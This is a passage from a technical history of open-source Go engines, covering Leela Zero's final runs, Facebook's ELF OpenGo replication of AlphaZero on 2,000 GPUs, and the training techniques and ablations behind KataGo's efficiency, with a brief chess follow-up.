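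The borrowing also makes it harder to tell how much computation Leela Zero's training took. In his comparison, Wu left out the computation behind the ELF data, and he had to estimate some of Leela Zero's own because part of its training data had gone offline. He calls the figures highly approximate. He found that KataGo needed about a tenth as much computation as Leela Zero, but Leela Zero's strength took more computation than he counted.

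Leela Zero and Facebook's project were both independent of DeepMind's code, but they had some influence on each other. Pascutto said in the European Go Federation interview that Facebook had followed Leela Zero "rather closely". He said Facebook's results, in turn, gave the volunteers a good idea of where their own run would end up, and that the weaknesses of Facebook's program helped them improve Leela Zero's play in handicap games.

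Leela Zero eventually caught up. In *LZ's progression*, a thread of test results, Vargo matched Leela Zero's network number 213 against an improved version of Facebook's network, giving both equal time, and Facebook's won 19 games to 18. With so few games, the true win rate could be anywhere between about a third and two thirds. In Wu's larger set of games, Leela Zero's last networks were well ahead of ELF OpenGo at equal playouts, but they had twice as many blocks, so each playout took about twice the computation.

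### The end of the run, and chess

In December 2019 the project stalled at 40x256. Sigaty (2019), in *End of Leela Zero Development January 31 2020?*, relayed Pascutto's announcement that the volunteers had played 500,000 games without a promotion. All the games in the training window now came from the same network, so more of them would add little. Pascutto enlarged the window to 750,000 games and lowered the learning rate one last time. He wrote that he did not have the time or energy to set up a second run and planned to close the server at the end of January. Three new networks passed the test within the week, and the server stayed up until 15 February 2021. Its page then directed volunteers to the SAI and KataGo projects.

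The same arrangement worked for chess. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a developer of the leading chess program Stockfish, announced Leela Chess Zero, which adapted Leela Zero's code and volunteer system to repeat AlphaZero's results. An early network running on a single mid-range graphics card scored 40 of 44 points against the grandmaster Andrew Tang, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*. It moved almost instantly, and Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second of computation would have prevented the blunder that lost it one of the games. In May 2019 Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest for chess programs. Its volunteers continued after Leela Zero closed, and by June 2025 they had generated more than 2.5 billion games.

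## ELF OpenGo: a replication on 2,000 GPUs

Facebook used 2,000 data-centre GPUs to run the method that Leela Zero's volunteers were running at home. A team of seven at the company's AI lab began in early 2018 and released ELF OpenGo on 2 May. The team had a head start because one member, Yuandong Tian, had co-written Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program that learned from human games. ELF OpenGo reused Darkforest's code for the rules of Go. ELF is the lab's general framework for training programs on games.

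The team wanted to replicate DeepMind's system closely enough that outsiders could use the copy to study the method. ELF OpenGo follows AlphaZero's training procedure, takes a few settings from AlphaGo Zero, and differs from both mainly where the papers left out details or where running on GPUs required a different setup.

ELF OpenGo refers to two networks. The best-known results came from the first, a 20x224 prototype that finished training in April 2018. The team had kept changing the code during training, mixing AlphaGo Zero's procedure with AlphaZero's, so Facebook itself could not repeat the run. It therefore trained a second network, 20x256, from scratch with a fixed procedure, and published the details in February 2019. Tian's slides on the project, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, label this stage "Reproduce our own progress!" and list the habits that make a run repeatable: fixing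 the random seeds, recording the exact command and code version of every run, and keeping the raw logs.

### The prototype against professionals and Leela Zero

Four South Korean professionals played the prototype five times each and lost all 20 games. At the time, Kim Ji-seok was ranked 3rd in the world, Shin Jin-seo 5th, Park Yeonghun 23rd and Choi Cheolhan 30th. The program ran on a single V100 GPU and took about 50 seconds a move, enough for some 80,000 playouts. It did not search during its opponent's turn. The players had no time limit, and most games lasted three to four hours, the longest more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a substantial bonus for winning.

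These conditions make the result much better evidence than the casual online games of Fine Art and Leela Zero, because the humans had a reason to try hard and as much time as they wanted. Twenty games is a small sample, but a program that won only 86% of its games against such players would have about a 1 in 20 chance of winning all 20, so ELF OpenGo's true win rate against them is probably higher.

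The record mixes versions of the program. The score was 14–0 at the release in May, and PyTorch's *Releases*, the project's download page, offers 12 of those games (the players asked Facebook to withhold two). In the first two, the program used a weaker, unreleased network and only 20,000 playouts a move. It still won both, which strengthens the result. Tian's slides also report a score of 27–0 against Taiwanese professionals with just 2,000 playouts a move, which takes little more than a second on a V100, but they don't give the players' names or ranks.

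Facebook first announced a score of 200–0 against Leela Zero. The Leela Zero team pointed out a problem, and the next day Tian and Zitnick corrected their post to say that a flaw in the setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended. With 50 seconds a move for both programs, the score was 198–2. Facebook then published 998 games played on 3 May, of which ELF OpenGo won 980, a gap of about 700 Elo points. Each program ran on a V100, and Leela Zero had fully tuned itself to the chip.

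Leela Zero's network, from 25 April, was 15x192 and needed a little over half as much computation per position as Facebook's. It was also still partway through training. The match shows how far ahead Facebook was that week, but not that its version of the method was better.

### Keeping 2,000 GPUs busy

For the second network, 2,000 V100s played games and eight more did the training. As in AlphaGo Zero, each self-play move took 1,600 playouts, and the training data came from the latest 500,000 games. The run lasted about 16 days and produced 20 million games, with 1.5 million training steps of 2,048 positions each, or about three billion positions. The learning rate started at 0.01, and the team divided it by ten every 500,000 steps. Wu estimates that the run used about 74 GPU-years, counting only up to the point from which the team took its final network.

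GPUs work efficiently only when they evaluate many positions at once, and a single game supplies too few. The team therefore ran 32 games side by side on each GPU and sent up to 128 positions through the network together. This made each game take longer. Playing 20 million games in 16 days on 2,000 GPUs took about 140 seconds of GPU time per game, so with 32 games sharing a GPU, each one lasted well over an hour. The training machine produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes, so by the time a game ended, the network used at its start was several versions old.

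At first the team followed AlphaGo Zero's scheme. About 100 extra GPUs played test games between the new network and the current one, and when a new network passed, every self-play worker threw away its unfinished games and started again. The team then switched to AlphaZero's scheme, which has no test. Workers load the latest network between moves and continue their games, so one network may play the opening and another the endgame. The switch raised the output of self-play games more than fivefold. Tian and colleagues found that mixing networks within a game had only a mild effect, and the training window already contained games from more than 25 networks.

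They also compared the two schemes by training a small 5x64 network with each for 12 hours. The network trained with AlphaZero's scheme beat the other 100-0. This test compares the schemes given equal hardware and time. It doesn't show which scheme would produce the stronger network from the same number of games, because AlphaZero's also generates more games in that time.

Only eight GPUs did the training because more would have outrun the supply of games. The run generated about 13 games for each training step, compared with 30 for AlphaZero and seven for AlphaGo Zero. When the ratio fell well below ten, Facebook's network learned poorly, probably because it saw the same positions too often and began to memorise them. (AlphaGo Zero evidently coped with seven, so the limit may depend on other settings.)

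Tian and colleagues say that the network reached superhuman strength after nine days. Four professionals had played the prototype under test conditions, but none played the new network that way, so the claim rests on games against other programs. The new network matched the prototype after roughly a million steps, which would be around day 11 at a steady pace. Nine days is plausible because the prototype had beaten the professionals comfortably, so a weaker network could still be superhuman, but the date is an estimate.

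The size of the final improvement is uncertain too. The paper reports that the finished network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, which implies a 70% win rate. It also reports a 60% win rate at the end of training, which corresponds to only 70 points. The team compared many versions and chose the one from step 1.29 million as the finished network, so it may well have been stronger than the last version.

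### Settings the papers left out

The most important setting missing from DeepMind's papers was the exploration constant, which controls how readily the search tries moves it has hardly looked at. Facebook's team settled on 1.5 in early experiments, then trained three shortened runs that differed only in this number, and the run with 1.5 clearly did best. DeepMind's constant starts at 1.25, so Facebook's value was close if both programs measured value on the same scale.

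The team set virtual loss, the temporary penalty that keeps parallel threads apart, to 1. This means the search treats a path that a thread is still exploring as if it had just led to a loss. Versions of the prototype with other values then played against this default. A penalty of 0.5 did about as well, winning 49% of its games, but 0.1 won only 22% and 5 won 30%. Threads crowd onto the same moves if the penalty is too small and are driven onto bad moves if it is too large.

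After move 30 of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero always plays the move with the most playouts. DeepMind's paper is also unclear about whether the policy's training target changes at that point. If the search gives 60% of its playouts to one move and 40% to another, the network could learn those shares or learn to put 100% on the first move. Facebook's team used the shares throughout the game.

Some of the trouble came from details that no one would expect the papers to discuss. The network rescales the numbers in each layer using running averages of their mean and spread, and in standard software these averages lag behind the changing weights. The lag made Facebook's network play worse. To fix this, the team recalculated the averages from scratch after every 1,000 training steps by running the network on 50 batches of positions.

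Self-play programs resign hopeless games to save computation. Early in the run, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. This skewed the recorded games toward White wins, and the network started to overfit to them. To correct this, the training program drew equal numbers of games won by Black and by White.

Even counting wins needed care. A server that requests 1,000 test games and counts only the first 400 to finish will favour whichever network wins quickly, because short games finish first. A group could easily make this mistake and promote the wrong networks for weeks.

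In one of the more informative experiments, the team mistakenly divided the policy's part of the loss by 362, so the network learned almost entirely from who won. It still reached the level of a good amateur, about 2 dan according to Tian, and then nearly stopped improving. The search needs a policy that narrows the 362 moves to the few worth examining, even when the network judges positions well.

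### Progress in zigzags

The network got stronger over the run as a whole, but its strength varied widely from one version to the next. Tian and colleagues played it against the prototype and two earlier versions of the prototype, one about as strong as an advanced amateur and the other as a typical professional. Its win rate against all three rose and fell sharply. They expected smaller swings as the learning rate fell, since each step then changes the weights less, but the swings didn't shrink. Between steps 300,000 and 400,000 the network even got worse for a while, though this didn't show in its rating against its own recent versions.

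These swings make it hard for a group to judge its own changes. If a network plays better after a new setting, the setting may have helped, or the team may have tested the network during an upswing. Finding out which requires testing many versions over many games, and smaller groups rarely had the resources to do that.

The team lowered the learning rate again, to 0.00001, and continued to two million steps, but the network barely improved and training became unstable. They attributed this to overfitting, because the network now changed so little that all its games came from nearly identical players. Leela Zero stalled in a similar way at the end of 2019. Judging by the win rates, Tian and colleagues also thought that 250,000 steps at each learning rate might have done as well as 500,000, which would have halved the main run.

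Agreement with human players was a poor measure of the network's progress. After 125,000 training steps, about 8% of the run, the network's first choice matched the professional's move 46% of the time in a sample of 1,000 games. That rate then stayed flat while the network overtook the professionals.

The team also tested the common idea that self-play should teach a network the endgame first, then the middle game and finally the opening, because only finished positions have a true score. The network did learn the opening last, partly because of the early overfitting, but it learned moves 61 to 120 as fast as moves 121 to 180. The accompanying blog post (Facebook, 2019) presents learning from the end as a clear contrast with humans, but the paper calls the trend weak.

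### Ladders

Beginners learn about ladders in their first few lessons. The chased group dies at the edge of the board if its path is clear, but if a stone of its own color is in the way, it escapes and the attacker's position is ruined. A person can see how the ladder ends by following the zigzag by eye.

ELF OpenGo never fully mastered ladders. Tian and colleagues collected 100 positions in which a ladder decided the game and tested the network on them throughout its training. Its error rate tended to fall while the learning rate stayed fixed, but rose after each cut in the learning rate and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 playouts to 6,400 reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

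The search has trouble with ladders because only one long sequence of moves is correct. If the policy gives each right move a probability of 90%, the chance of picking 30 right moves in a row is about 4%, so few playouts reach the end of the ladder, where the result becomes clear. The network can't easily make up for this. Facebook's researchers suspect that it memorises ladders of particular lengths and positions instead of learning the rule, and that each extra length needs more training. Distance alone is not the obstacle, since the network's 20 blocks contain enough layers to carry information across the whole board.

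The program lost some games because of this weakness and nearly lost others. One of Leela Zero's 18 wins came after ELF OpenGo misread a ladder, as Uberdude noted when the games came out. In another game, against one of the professionals, ELF OpenGo tried to save two stones that were already caught in a ladder. Its estimate then showed it behind, but the professional couldn't hold the lead. According to Tian, the program is strong anyway because it usually plays other moves and avoids such situations. The developers could have written a ladder reader by hand in about an afternoon, since old Go programs had them, but they left it out to stay true to DeepMind's approach.

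### What more search adds

Doubling the number of playouts made the finished network about 200 Elo points stronger. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's size limits its strength. A network that had already learned everything the search can find would gain little from more search.

With twice as many playouts as its opponent, ELF OpenGo won 80% to 90% of its games as White but only 55% to 75% as Black, and the benefit to Black shrank almost to nothing at the highest counts, around 25,000 playouts. The likely reason is the komi of 7.5 points. If it leaves Black slightly behind from the first move, a strong enough White will keep its lead however hard Black searches.

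In its 20–0 win over the Koreans, the program searched 50 times as much as it did in self-play, or between five and six doublings. At 200 Elo points per doubling, that would add 1,100 points, although the real figure is smaller because the gains for Black fade. The games therefore show that the program is superhuman on a V100 with 50 seconds a move, but they can't by themselves show how strong the network is with 1,600 playouts.

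### What Facebook gave away

The licence of the May 2018 release lets anyone reuse the code and the prototype. In February 2019, Facebook also released the finished network, all 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks, one for every 1,000 training steps. It acknowledged that most researchers could not afford to repeat the run even with the code. With the released games, they could skip the most expensive part of the run, which was generating those games.

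Go players got a strong program that ran on an ordinary gaming PC, and an archive of its analyses of 87,000 professional games going back to 1700. An official of the Korea Baduk Association said in Facebook's post that almost every competitive professional in the country was using the program to study. The post was company publicity, but the Japanese professional Ohashi gave a consistent account.

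By then ELF OpenGo no longer had a clear lead among the open programs. On the day the finished network came out, Leela Zero's volunteers played it against their best 40-block network. Leela Zero won 60 games to 34, according to a count posted in Uberdude's thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* (2019). Both sides had equal playouts, which favoured Leela Zero's larger network, so Facebook's claim to have the strongest open program on equal hardware could still have been true.

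The released games let people train Go networks without any self-play. Tristan Cazenave, a computer scientist in Paris, gave his master's students 500,000 of them and had their networks compete in weekly tournaments. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020) then used 1.35 million games, with 302 million positions, to compare network designs. A design borrowed from image recognition on phones predicted the program's moves better than AlphaZero's design did, with far fewer weights. Training a large network of this kind took about 12 days on one V100.

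Cazenave also found that data from a stronger player can be harder to learn from. A small network of AlphaZero's design learned to predict the winner from ELF OpenGo's games but failed to do so from Leela Zero's. He suggests that Leela Zero resigned long before the end, in positions that are difficult to judge, while games by the weaker ELF OpenGo contained more positions that are easy to judge.

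Other researchers examined what the network had learned. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used about 9,500 amateur games with written comments by volunteer reviewers. They fed the positions to ELF OpenGo's network and trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activity in each layer, which Go terms the reviewer had used. For "pincer", an attack on a stone approaching a corner, the best classifier scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Although the network was trained without human games, its layers held information that corresponds to terms human players use.

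For training data, *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) replaced the ELF and Leela Zero games with a million KataGo games, because KataGo played at a much higher level.

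## How KataGo trains with less compute

Facebook's team followed DeepMind's method as closely as it could. David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, wanted to know how much of that method's computation was unnecessary. He started KataGo as a personal project. His first networks learned from existing games, which takes far less compute than self-play. But some of his ideas made sense only in a self-play run, and Jane Street supported the larger runs.

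KataGo starts from random play and learns only from its own games, as AlphaGo Zero did. It overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation.

According to KataGo's training history, the first serious run took seven days in February 2019 on up to 35 V100s and ended barely above human level. The second, in May and June, passed that level after three and a half days on at most 28 V100s. It took at most 98 GPU-days to get there, compared with up to 245 for the whole first run. Wu had found better settings in the meantime, and Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* also mentions major bug fixes and minor optimisations. So part of KataGo's efficiency comes from careful engineering rather than any specific technique.

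### The June run

The second run lasted 19 days and used about 27 V100s on average. Sixteen GPUs played games for the first two days, and 24 did after that. Two more tested new networks, and one did the training, or two when a larger network was in preparation. The run produced 4.2 million games, about a fifth as many as ELF OpenGo's. At most half of them were on the full 19-by-19 board. KataGo played the rest on smaller boards, down to 9-by-9, and also varied the komi and some details of the rules, so that one network would learn to handle them all.

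The network grew in four stages:

| Network | In use until day | Games by then | Rough strength at 1,600 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x96 | 0.75 | 0.4 million | strong or top amateur |
| 10x128 | 1.75 | 1.0 million | strong professional |
| 15x192 | 7.5 | 2.5 million | superhuman |
| 20x256 | 19 | 4.2 million | superhuman |

The strengths are Wu's estimates from matches against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. No professionals took part.

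KataGo's early games take less computation because they use small networks. Evaluating a position with the 6x96 network takes about 1/24 of the computation needed with the 20x256 network. If games were equally long at every stage, playing all 4.2 million with the largest network would have taken about 1.6 times as much computation. Leela Zero's developers had decided case by case when to enlarge their network. KataGo trains the next size alongside the current one, on the same games, and switches when the larger network's average loss has fallen to the level of the smaller one's.

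The pool of recent positions used for training grows as well, from 250,000 at the start to about 22 million. The earliest games are close to random and should be discarded quickly, while later games stay useful for longer. Each candidate network is a weighted average of several recent snapshots, which may reduce the kind of zigzags that Facebook's team saw. The candidate must then win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network, an easier test than AlphaGo Zero's 55%.

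Wu measured what his main techniques contributed by running ablations, which are training runs with one component removed. Each took about two days and used the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations by a 20x256 network. He expressed each result as a factor, where 1.60 means that the reduced run needed 1.60 times as much self-play as the full version to reach the same strength. In that case, the full version would have needed about 1.6 billion evaluations to match the reduced run.

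### Deep searches for a quarter of the moves

Each search in a self-play game gives the network a new policy target, but the whole game gives it only one result. p3achyjr, a programmer who built a similar Go program, puts the ratio at 275 to 1 for a 275-move game. Because hundreds of similar positions share the same result, the network can easily memorise it instead of learning to judge the positions.

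The value output would therefore learn best from many quick games, even if the play were a little worse. The first AlphaGo had already trained a decent value network on games played without any search. The policy needs longer searches, because in a short search the playouts mostly follow the network's own probabilities and the target just repeats what the network already predicted. Wu cites informal tests from the Leela Zero project in which the policy learned best with close to AlphaZero's 800 playouts. Any fixed number of playouts is too high for the value output or too low for the policy.

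KataGo varies the number at random from move to move, which Wu calls playout cap randomization. At the start of the run, a quarter of the moves got a full search of 600 playouts and the rest a fast one of 100. Only the positions with a full search went into the training data. The fast searches just moved the game along, and KataGo turned off the exploratory noise for them so that they played as well as they could. The average cost of a move was

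0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts.

With the same computation, KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games (600/225) as it would with 600 playouts on every move. Each game supplied a quarter as many policy targets, so the total number of policy targets fell by a third (2.67 × 0.25 = 0.67). After two days, Wu raised the playout limits to 1,000 and 200. The average rose to 400, which gives 2.5 times as many games as a fixed 1,000 and 37.5% fewer policy targets.

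Compared with using a fixed 225 playouts per move, KataGo's method produces the same number of games but only a quarter as many policy targets, each from a search 2.7 times as large. This helps only if the size of the search matters more than the number of targets, which has to be tested by experiment.

Wu compared the randomised version with five runs that used a fixed number of playouts (100, 150, 200, 250 and 600). All five learned more slowly, and he estimates that randomisation sped up learning by a factor of 1.37. In an informal test, the 600-playout run had so few games to learn from that its network overfitted badly. Wu doubled the size of its training pool to compensate, but thinks this did not entirely solve the problem.

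### Exploring without learning the bad moves

Like AlphaZero, KataGo adds random noise to the policy at the position where a search starts:

P = 0.75 × (network's probability) + 0.25 × (noise)

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1% and the noise is 8%. The search then treats it as a 2% move and will probably try it. But the first evaluation of a good surprising move is often bad, because the network hasn't learned the idea yet. The search then drops the move after one playout and never finds the follow-up that makes it work.

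KataGo makes the search persist a little longer. Once a move has received any playout at all, the search must give it at least

n = √(2 × P × N)

playouts, where N is the total so far. For the 2% move and 600 playouts this is √24, or 4.9, so the move gets five. The square root keeps the cost down, since four times as much search only doubles the forced playouts.

Most of these moves are bad, though, and the policy is trained to predict each move's share of the playouts. If a move got five playouts out of 600, the network would learn to give it a probability of 0.8%, eight times what it gave before. AlphaZero has a milder version of this problem, because its noise also sends playouts to bad moves and its network learns to predict those playouts.

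KataGo removes the forced playouts before it saves the target. It finds the move with the most playouts, then subtracts up to n playouts from every other move, as long as that move's PUCT score stays below the top move's score. KataGo uses an exploration constant of 1.1 in the PUCT formula. If a move has only one playout left, KataGo removes that one too.

Say the reference move has 400 of the 600 playouts, an average value of 0.10 and a probability of 50%. Its score is

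0.10 + 1.1 × 0.50 × 24.5 / 401 = 0.134.

The 2% move turned out badly, with an average of −0.30. If it keeps only one of its five playouts, its score is

−0.30 + 1.1 × 0.02 × 24.5 / 2 = −0.03,

which is still below 0.134. All four can go, and then the last. The training target for the move becomes zero. If the move had turned out well, with an average of 0.15 after 40 playouts, its score would be 0.163. That is already above the reference, so KataGo subtracts nothing, and the network learns that the move deserves attention.

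Removing both steps from the training gave a factor of 1.25, the smallest of the six. Wu compared the policies of two 10-block networks on a sample position, and the one trained without pruning gave noticeably more probability to pointless moves near the edges. He considers this particular use of pruning less important than the principle behind it, which is that a developer can adjust the search and the training target separately. In AlphaZero, any change to how the search spreads its playouts also changes what the network learns. Wu found in informal tests that other search formulas could disrupt training even when they made the program play better.

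### Information from the whole board

Each ordinary layer passes information only one point across the board, but some facts in Go concern the entire board. The clearest example is ko, a shape in which the players could capture a single stone back and forth forever. The rules forbid an immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back first plays a threat anywhere else on the board that the opponent has to answer. Whether a move in one corner is good can therefore depend on a ko in the opposite corner.

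KataGo adds a shortcut called global pooling to three of the 20 blocks in its largest network. The network takes 64 of the 256 channels and reduces each of them, over the whole board, to three numbers: its average, the average scaled by the size of the board, and its maximum. That makes 192 numbers. The network multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights and adds one result to each of the other 192 channels, at every point of the board. In a formula, for channel *j*,

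new value at a point = old value at that point + Σ (weight × pooled number),

with the same sum at all 361 points. If one channel lights up at a ko, its maximum is high, and the next layers everywhere know that a ko is under way. The policy and value outputs use pooling too.

Wu had developed this earlier, in experiments on networks that learned to predict human players' moves. His repository for that work, GoNN, describes what the 16 pooled channels in one small network had learned. One responded to ko fights, and in a test position the network suggested distant ko threats when there was a ko and dropped them when there wasn't. Others tracked whether the game was in its opening, middle or end. Two measured the areas each player controlled, which the network could use to determine who was ahead and whether to take risks. Five reacted to the last moves in ways that Wu could not explain.

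In a later test, he trained networks on games by Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. At 400 playouts a move, the network with pooling was nearly 80 Elo points stronger than two networks without it. Pooling added almost no computation because the pooled channels replaced ordinary ones.

In KataGo's self-play, the factor was 1.60. Pooling made little difference early in the run and more towards the end, perhaps because a network has to learn local fighting before a distant ko matters much.

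### Predicting the opponent's reply

KataGo's network also predicts what the opponent will play next. The second set of move probabilities has its own term in the loss,

−0.15 × Σ π′(m) log p′(m),

where the sum runs over all moves *m*, π′ is the policy target for the following turn and p′ is the network's prediction. The weight of 0.15 makes an error here count for much less than an error in the main policy. The program never uses this prediction when it plays.

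Predicting the opponent's reply as well as the next move gives the network more training signal from each position. To predict a reply, the layers that both outputs share have to represent what each side is threatening, which also helps in choosing a move. The additional target also makes it harder for the network to reach a low loss by memorising. It improved training efficiency by a factor of 1.30, with almost no extra computation.

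### Ownership and score

The result of a game is one bit of information, so a network that predicts it wrongly learns very little about why. Suppose the network gave Black a 70% chance of winning and Black lost because a group of stones died in the upper left. Training on that error lowers the network's estimate for similar positions, but the error doesn't identify the upper left as the cause. Training therefore adjusts weights throughout the network, including those that judged the rest of the board correctly, and many more games are needed before the errors average out. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

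The final position contains much more than the result. It shows who owns each of the 361 points and how large the winning margin is. KataGo trains its network to predict all of this. On a full-sized board, the ownership term is

−(1.5 / 361) × Σ log(probability given to the actual owner),

summed over the points. If the network gives the right owner 90% at every point, the term comes to 0.16. If it gives the right owner only 10% at 30 points in the upper left, and 90% elsewhere, it comes to 0.43, and two thirds of that comes from the 30 points. The correction is large where the network was wrong and small everywhere else.

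Two further terms cover the final margin, for which the network gives a whole set of probabilities, one for each possible score. The first is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the probability of the actual score. By itself it treats every wrong guess alike. The second term compares running totals instead:

0.02 × Σ (actual running total − predicted running total)²

If White wins by 5.5 points and the network had put all its probability on 7.5, the two totals differ at two of the possible scores and the sum is 2. If it had put all its probability on 31.5, the sum would be 26, so the network also learns something from a near miss.

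Removing these targets slowed learning by a factor of 1.65, more than removing any other technique did. The targets still helped at the end of the two-day runs, when the networks had reached roughly professional level and could presumably judge territory well. Wu concludes, as a rule of thumb, that when a network has to predict a sum or combination of smaller events, training it to predict those events too is likely to help, though he doubts he is the first to notice this.

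The ownership labels require finished games, so KataGo's self-play games never end in resignation. When one side has had less than a 5% chance of winning for five turns in a row, the program reduces its search and saves fewer positions, down to one in ten when the chance is near zero. Wu found that this took only slightly more compute than resigning. Finishing games also avoids the skewed results that early resignations caused in ELF OpenGo's training.

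KataGo uses its score estimate in the search as well, so unlike Fine Art it prefers a large win to a narrow one. It adds a small bonus for points,

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / 19),

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin that the network expected when the search began, and c was 0.5 at first and 0.4 later. Doing 19 points better than expected adds 0.25, while a win instead of a loss is worth 2. The arctangent levels off, so the program has little reason to gamble on an enormous margin. Wu added the bonus mainly for people who study with the program and for handicap games.

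Wu mostly guessed the weights of these new terms, aiming to make each term 10% to 40% as large as the main ones. He lacked the resources for the runs needed to tune the weights.

### Go knowledge in the inputs

Besides the stones and recent moves, KataGo's network receives a few facts that ordinary code computes in advance. The code marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, moves that would start such a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again. Two small rules also speed up the end of the game, when only passes and pointless moves remain.

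KataGo's inputs mark which stones are in a ladder. Ladders were a lasting weakness of ELF OpenGo, and Wu had tried several ways around the problem in earlier experiments. A network with three or four blocks could learn to recognise ladders about ten points long if it had no other task. When it also had to predict moves, it learned nearly every kind of short capture but still failed on long ladders. Marking laddered stones in the input worked better than training the network to find them.

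Even then, it sometimes tried to rescue stones that its input marked as lost. Wu suspected that the cause was its training on human games. Strong players rarely run from a ladder that works, so those games contain few examples of what happens to someone who does. A program that learns from self-play makes this mistake itself and loses the game, so he expected self-play training to fix the problem.

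KataGo learned more slowly by a factor of 1.55 without the extra inputs and the two rules for the end of the game. All of this knowledge follows from the rules of Go and includes no judgments about which moves are good. But a person who knew Go chose to include liberties and ladders, a kind of decision DeepMind had deliberately avoided.

### Adding up the ablations

After two days, the full version had a rating of 1,329 on a scale that applies only to these runs. The table shows how far below that each reduced run was.

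| Removed | Elo points lost | Factor | Specific to Go? | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playout cap randomization | 87 | 1.37 | no | none known |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 53 | 1.25 | no | none known |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 | no | Wu's earlier networks; image recognition |
| Predicting the reply | 74 | 1.30 | no | Darkforest |
| Ownership and score targets | 190 | 1.65 | yes | CGI |
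| Go-specific inputs and rules | 161 | 1.55 | yes | older Go networks |

The product of the six factors is about 9.1. The four general techniques contribute a factor of about 3.6 (1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30), and the two that use knowledge of Go contribute about 2.6 (1.65 × 1.55). A developer using only the general techniques would therefore still have kept the larger part of the gain.

Wu suspects that the factor of 9.1 is too low. Global pooling, reply prediction and forced playouts all had little effect on the first day and more on the second, and the real run lasted another 17 days. If their benefit kept growing, the two-day factors leave out most of it. Wu's experiments with human games are some evidence against this, because early differences between networks tended to shrink as training went on. But those networks learned from a fixed collection of games. In self-play, a better network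 also generates better games to learn from, so an early lead can grow.

Multiplying the factors assumes that each technique saves the same share of computation whether or not the others are present. Predicting the reply and predicting ownership both make it harder for the network to memorise. When Wu removes one, the other can partly make up for it, so each looks less important than it is, and removing both might multiply the computation needed by more than 1.30 × 1.65. Other techniques may work only together, so that removing either one loses the whole joint benefit and the product counts it twice. A run with none of the six techniques would have measured their combined saving, but Wu removed them only one at a time.

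Chance could also explain some of these differences. In Wu's earlier experiments, one pair of networks ended up 74 Elo points apart even though they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. He concluded that a single comparison between two designs is weak evidence. Removing reply prediction lost 74 points and removing forced playouts lost 53, neither of which is larger than that gap. The two Elo scales are not quite comparable, but these two effects are the least certain. Removing playout cap randomization lost only 87 points, but the run that used it beat five separate runs with fixed numbers of playouts. The three largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance.

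If the factor of nine is accurate, a further factor of five or six in the fiftyfold saving remains unexplained. Besides the possible underestimate, Wu points to differences in infrastructure and implementation. The growing network also contributes, but the factor of nine excludes its effect because all the ablation runs used it.

### Where the ideas came from

Of KataGo's six techniques for reducing training compute, only playout cap randomization and forced playouts with pruning were new. Together, these two reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, and the other four reduce it by a factor of about 5.3.

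Reply prediction came from Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program, where it helped a network learn from human games. ELF OpenGo left it out because it was replicating DeepMind's system. CGI had trained with ownership and a range of komi values in 2017, also using human games. A network for the Chinese program Golaxy could apparently predict scores too, but its developers had published nothing about the method. Liberties and ladders were standard network inputs before AlphaGo Zero.

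Global pooling is a less clear case. Wu added it to his own networks in December 2017 and had not seen it in any published Go network. Image researchers were then working on a very similar design called Squeeze-and-Excitation, which uses averages over the whole picture to strengthen or weaken each channel.

Without global pooling, the efficiency gains from techniques that other Go programs had already used multiply to a factor of about 3.3. Those programs' developers had shown that the techniques helped networks learn from human games, and Wu found that they still helped in self-play. This was not obvious in 2018. AlphaGo Zero had beaten every earlier program after DeepMind removed nearly all the special features, so such features no longer seemed to matter.

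### Other programs and other games

Wu expected the general techniques to be useful outside Go. The evidence so far is limited, and most of it concerns global pooling. By the time he revised his paper, Leela Chess Zero and an open Go project called MiniGo were already using Squeeze-and-Excitation or something like it. p3achyjr used a related layer that spreads information across the board, and found that with two of these layers the network stopped playing useless moves on the first and second lines much sooner.

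The most detailed test of KataGo's methods is in chess. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) tried several of them and trained a program from random play in two and a half days on eight gaming GPUs, rented for $43.

Braun rejected the mixture of fast and full searches. A quarter of the moves got full searches of 600 playouts and the rest got fast searches of 150, so the fast searches took 43% of the playouts but supplied no positions for the main training targets. In Go, fast searches help by producing more game results, which are scarce. Braun's chess games lasted only about 104 moves, counting both sides, and their outcomes were often clear earlier, so his network was already learning to judge positions without the extra games. The mixture also left the GPU underused, because only a quarter of the games still had positions to evaluate once the fast searches had finished.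 Braun based his choice on this reasoning and reports no match between networks trained with and without the mixture.

Braun kept forced playouts with pruning, global pooling and a prediction of the next move's policy, but can't say how much any of them contributed. Pooling seemed to speed up learning but made no clear difference to final strength, and the records of that comparison no longer exist. He never tested the next-move prediction in a long matched run. Chess has no direct equivalent of territory ownership, so his network instead predicted how many moves were left in the game.

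Starting with a small network worked repeatedly in chess, but switching to a larger one caused problems. Braun first used the training loss to decide when the larger network was ready, much as KataGo does. The larger network had trained more on the same positions, which lowered its loss without making it play as well, so the program switched to a network about 270 Elo points weaker than the old one. Braun then required the larger network to do about as well as the smaller one in two matches in a row.

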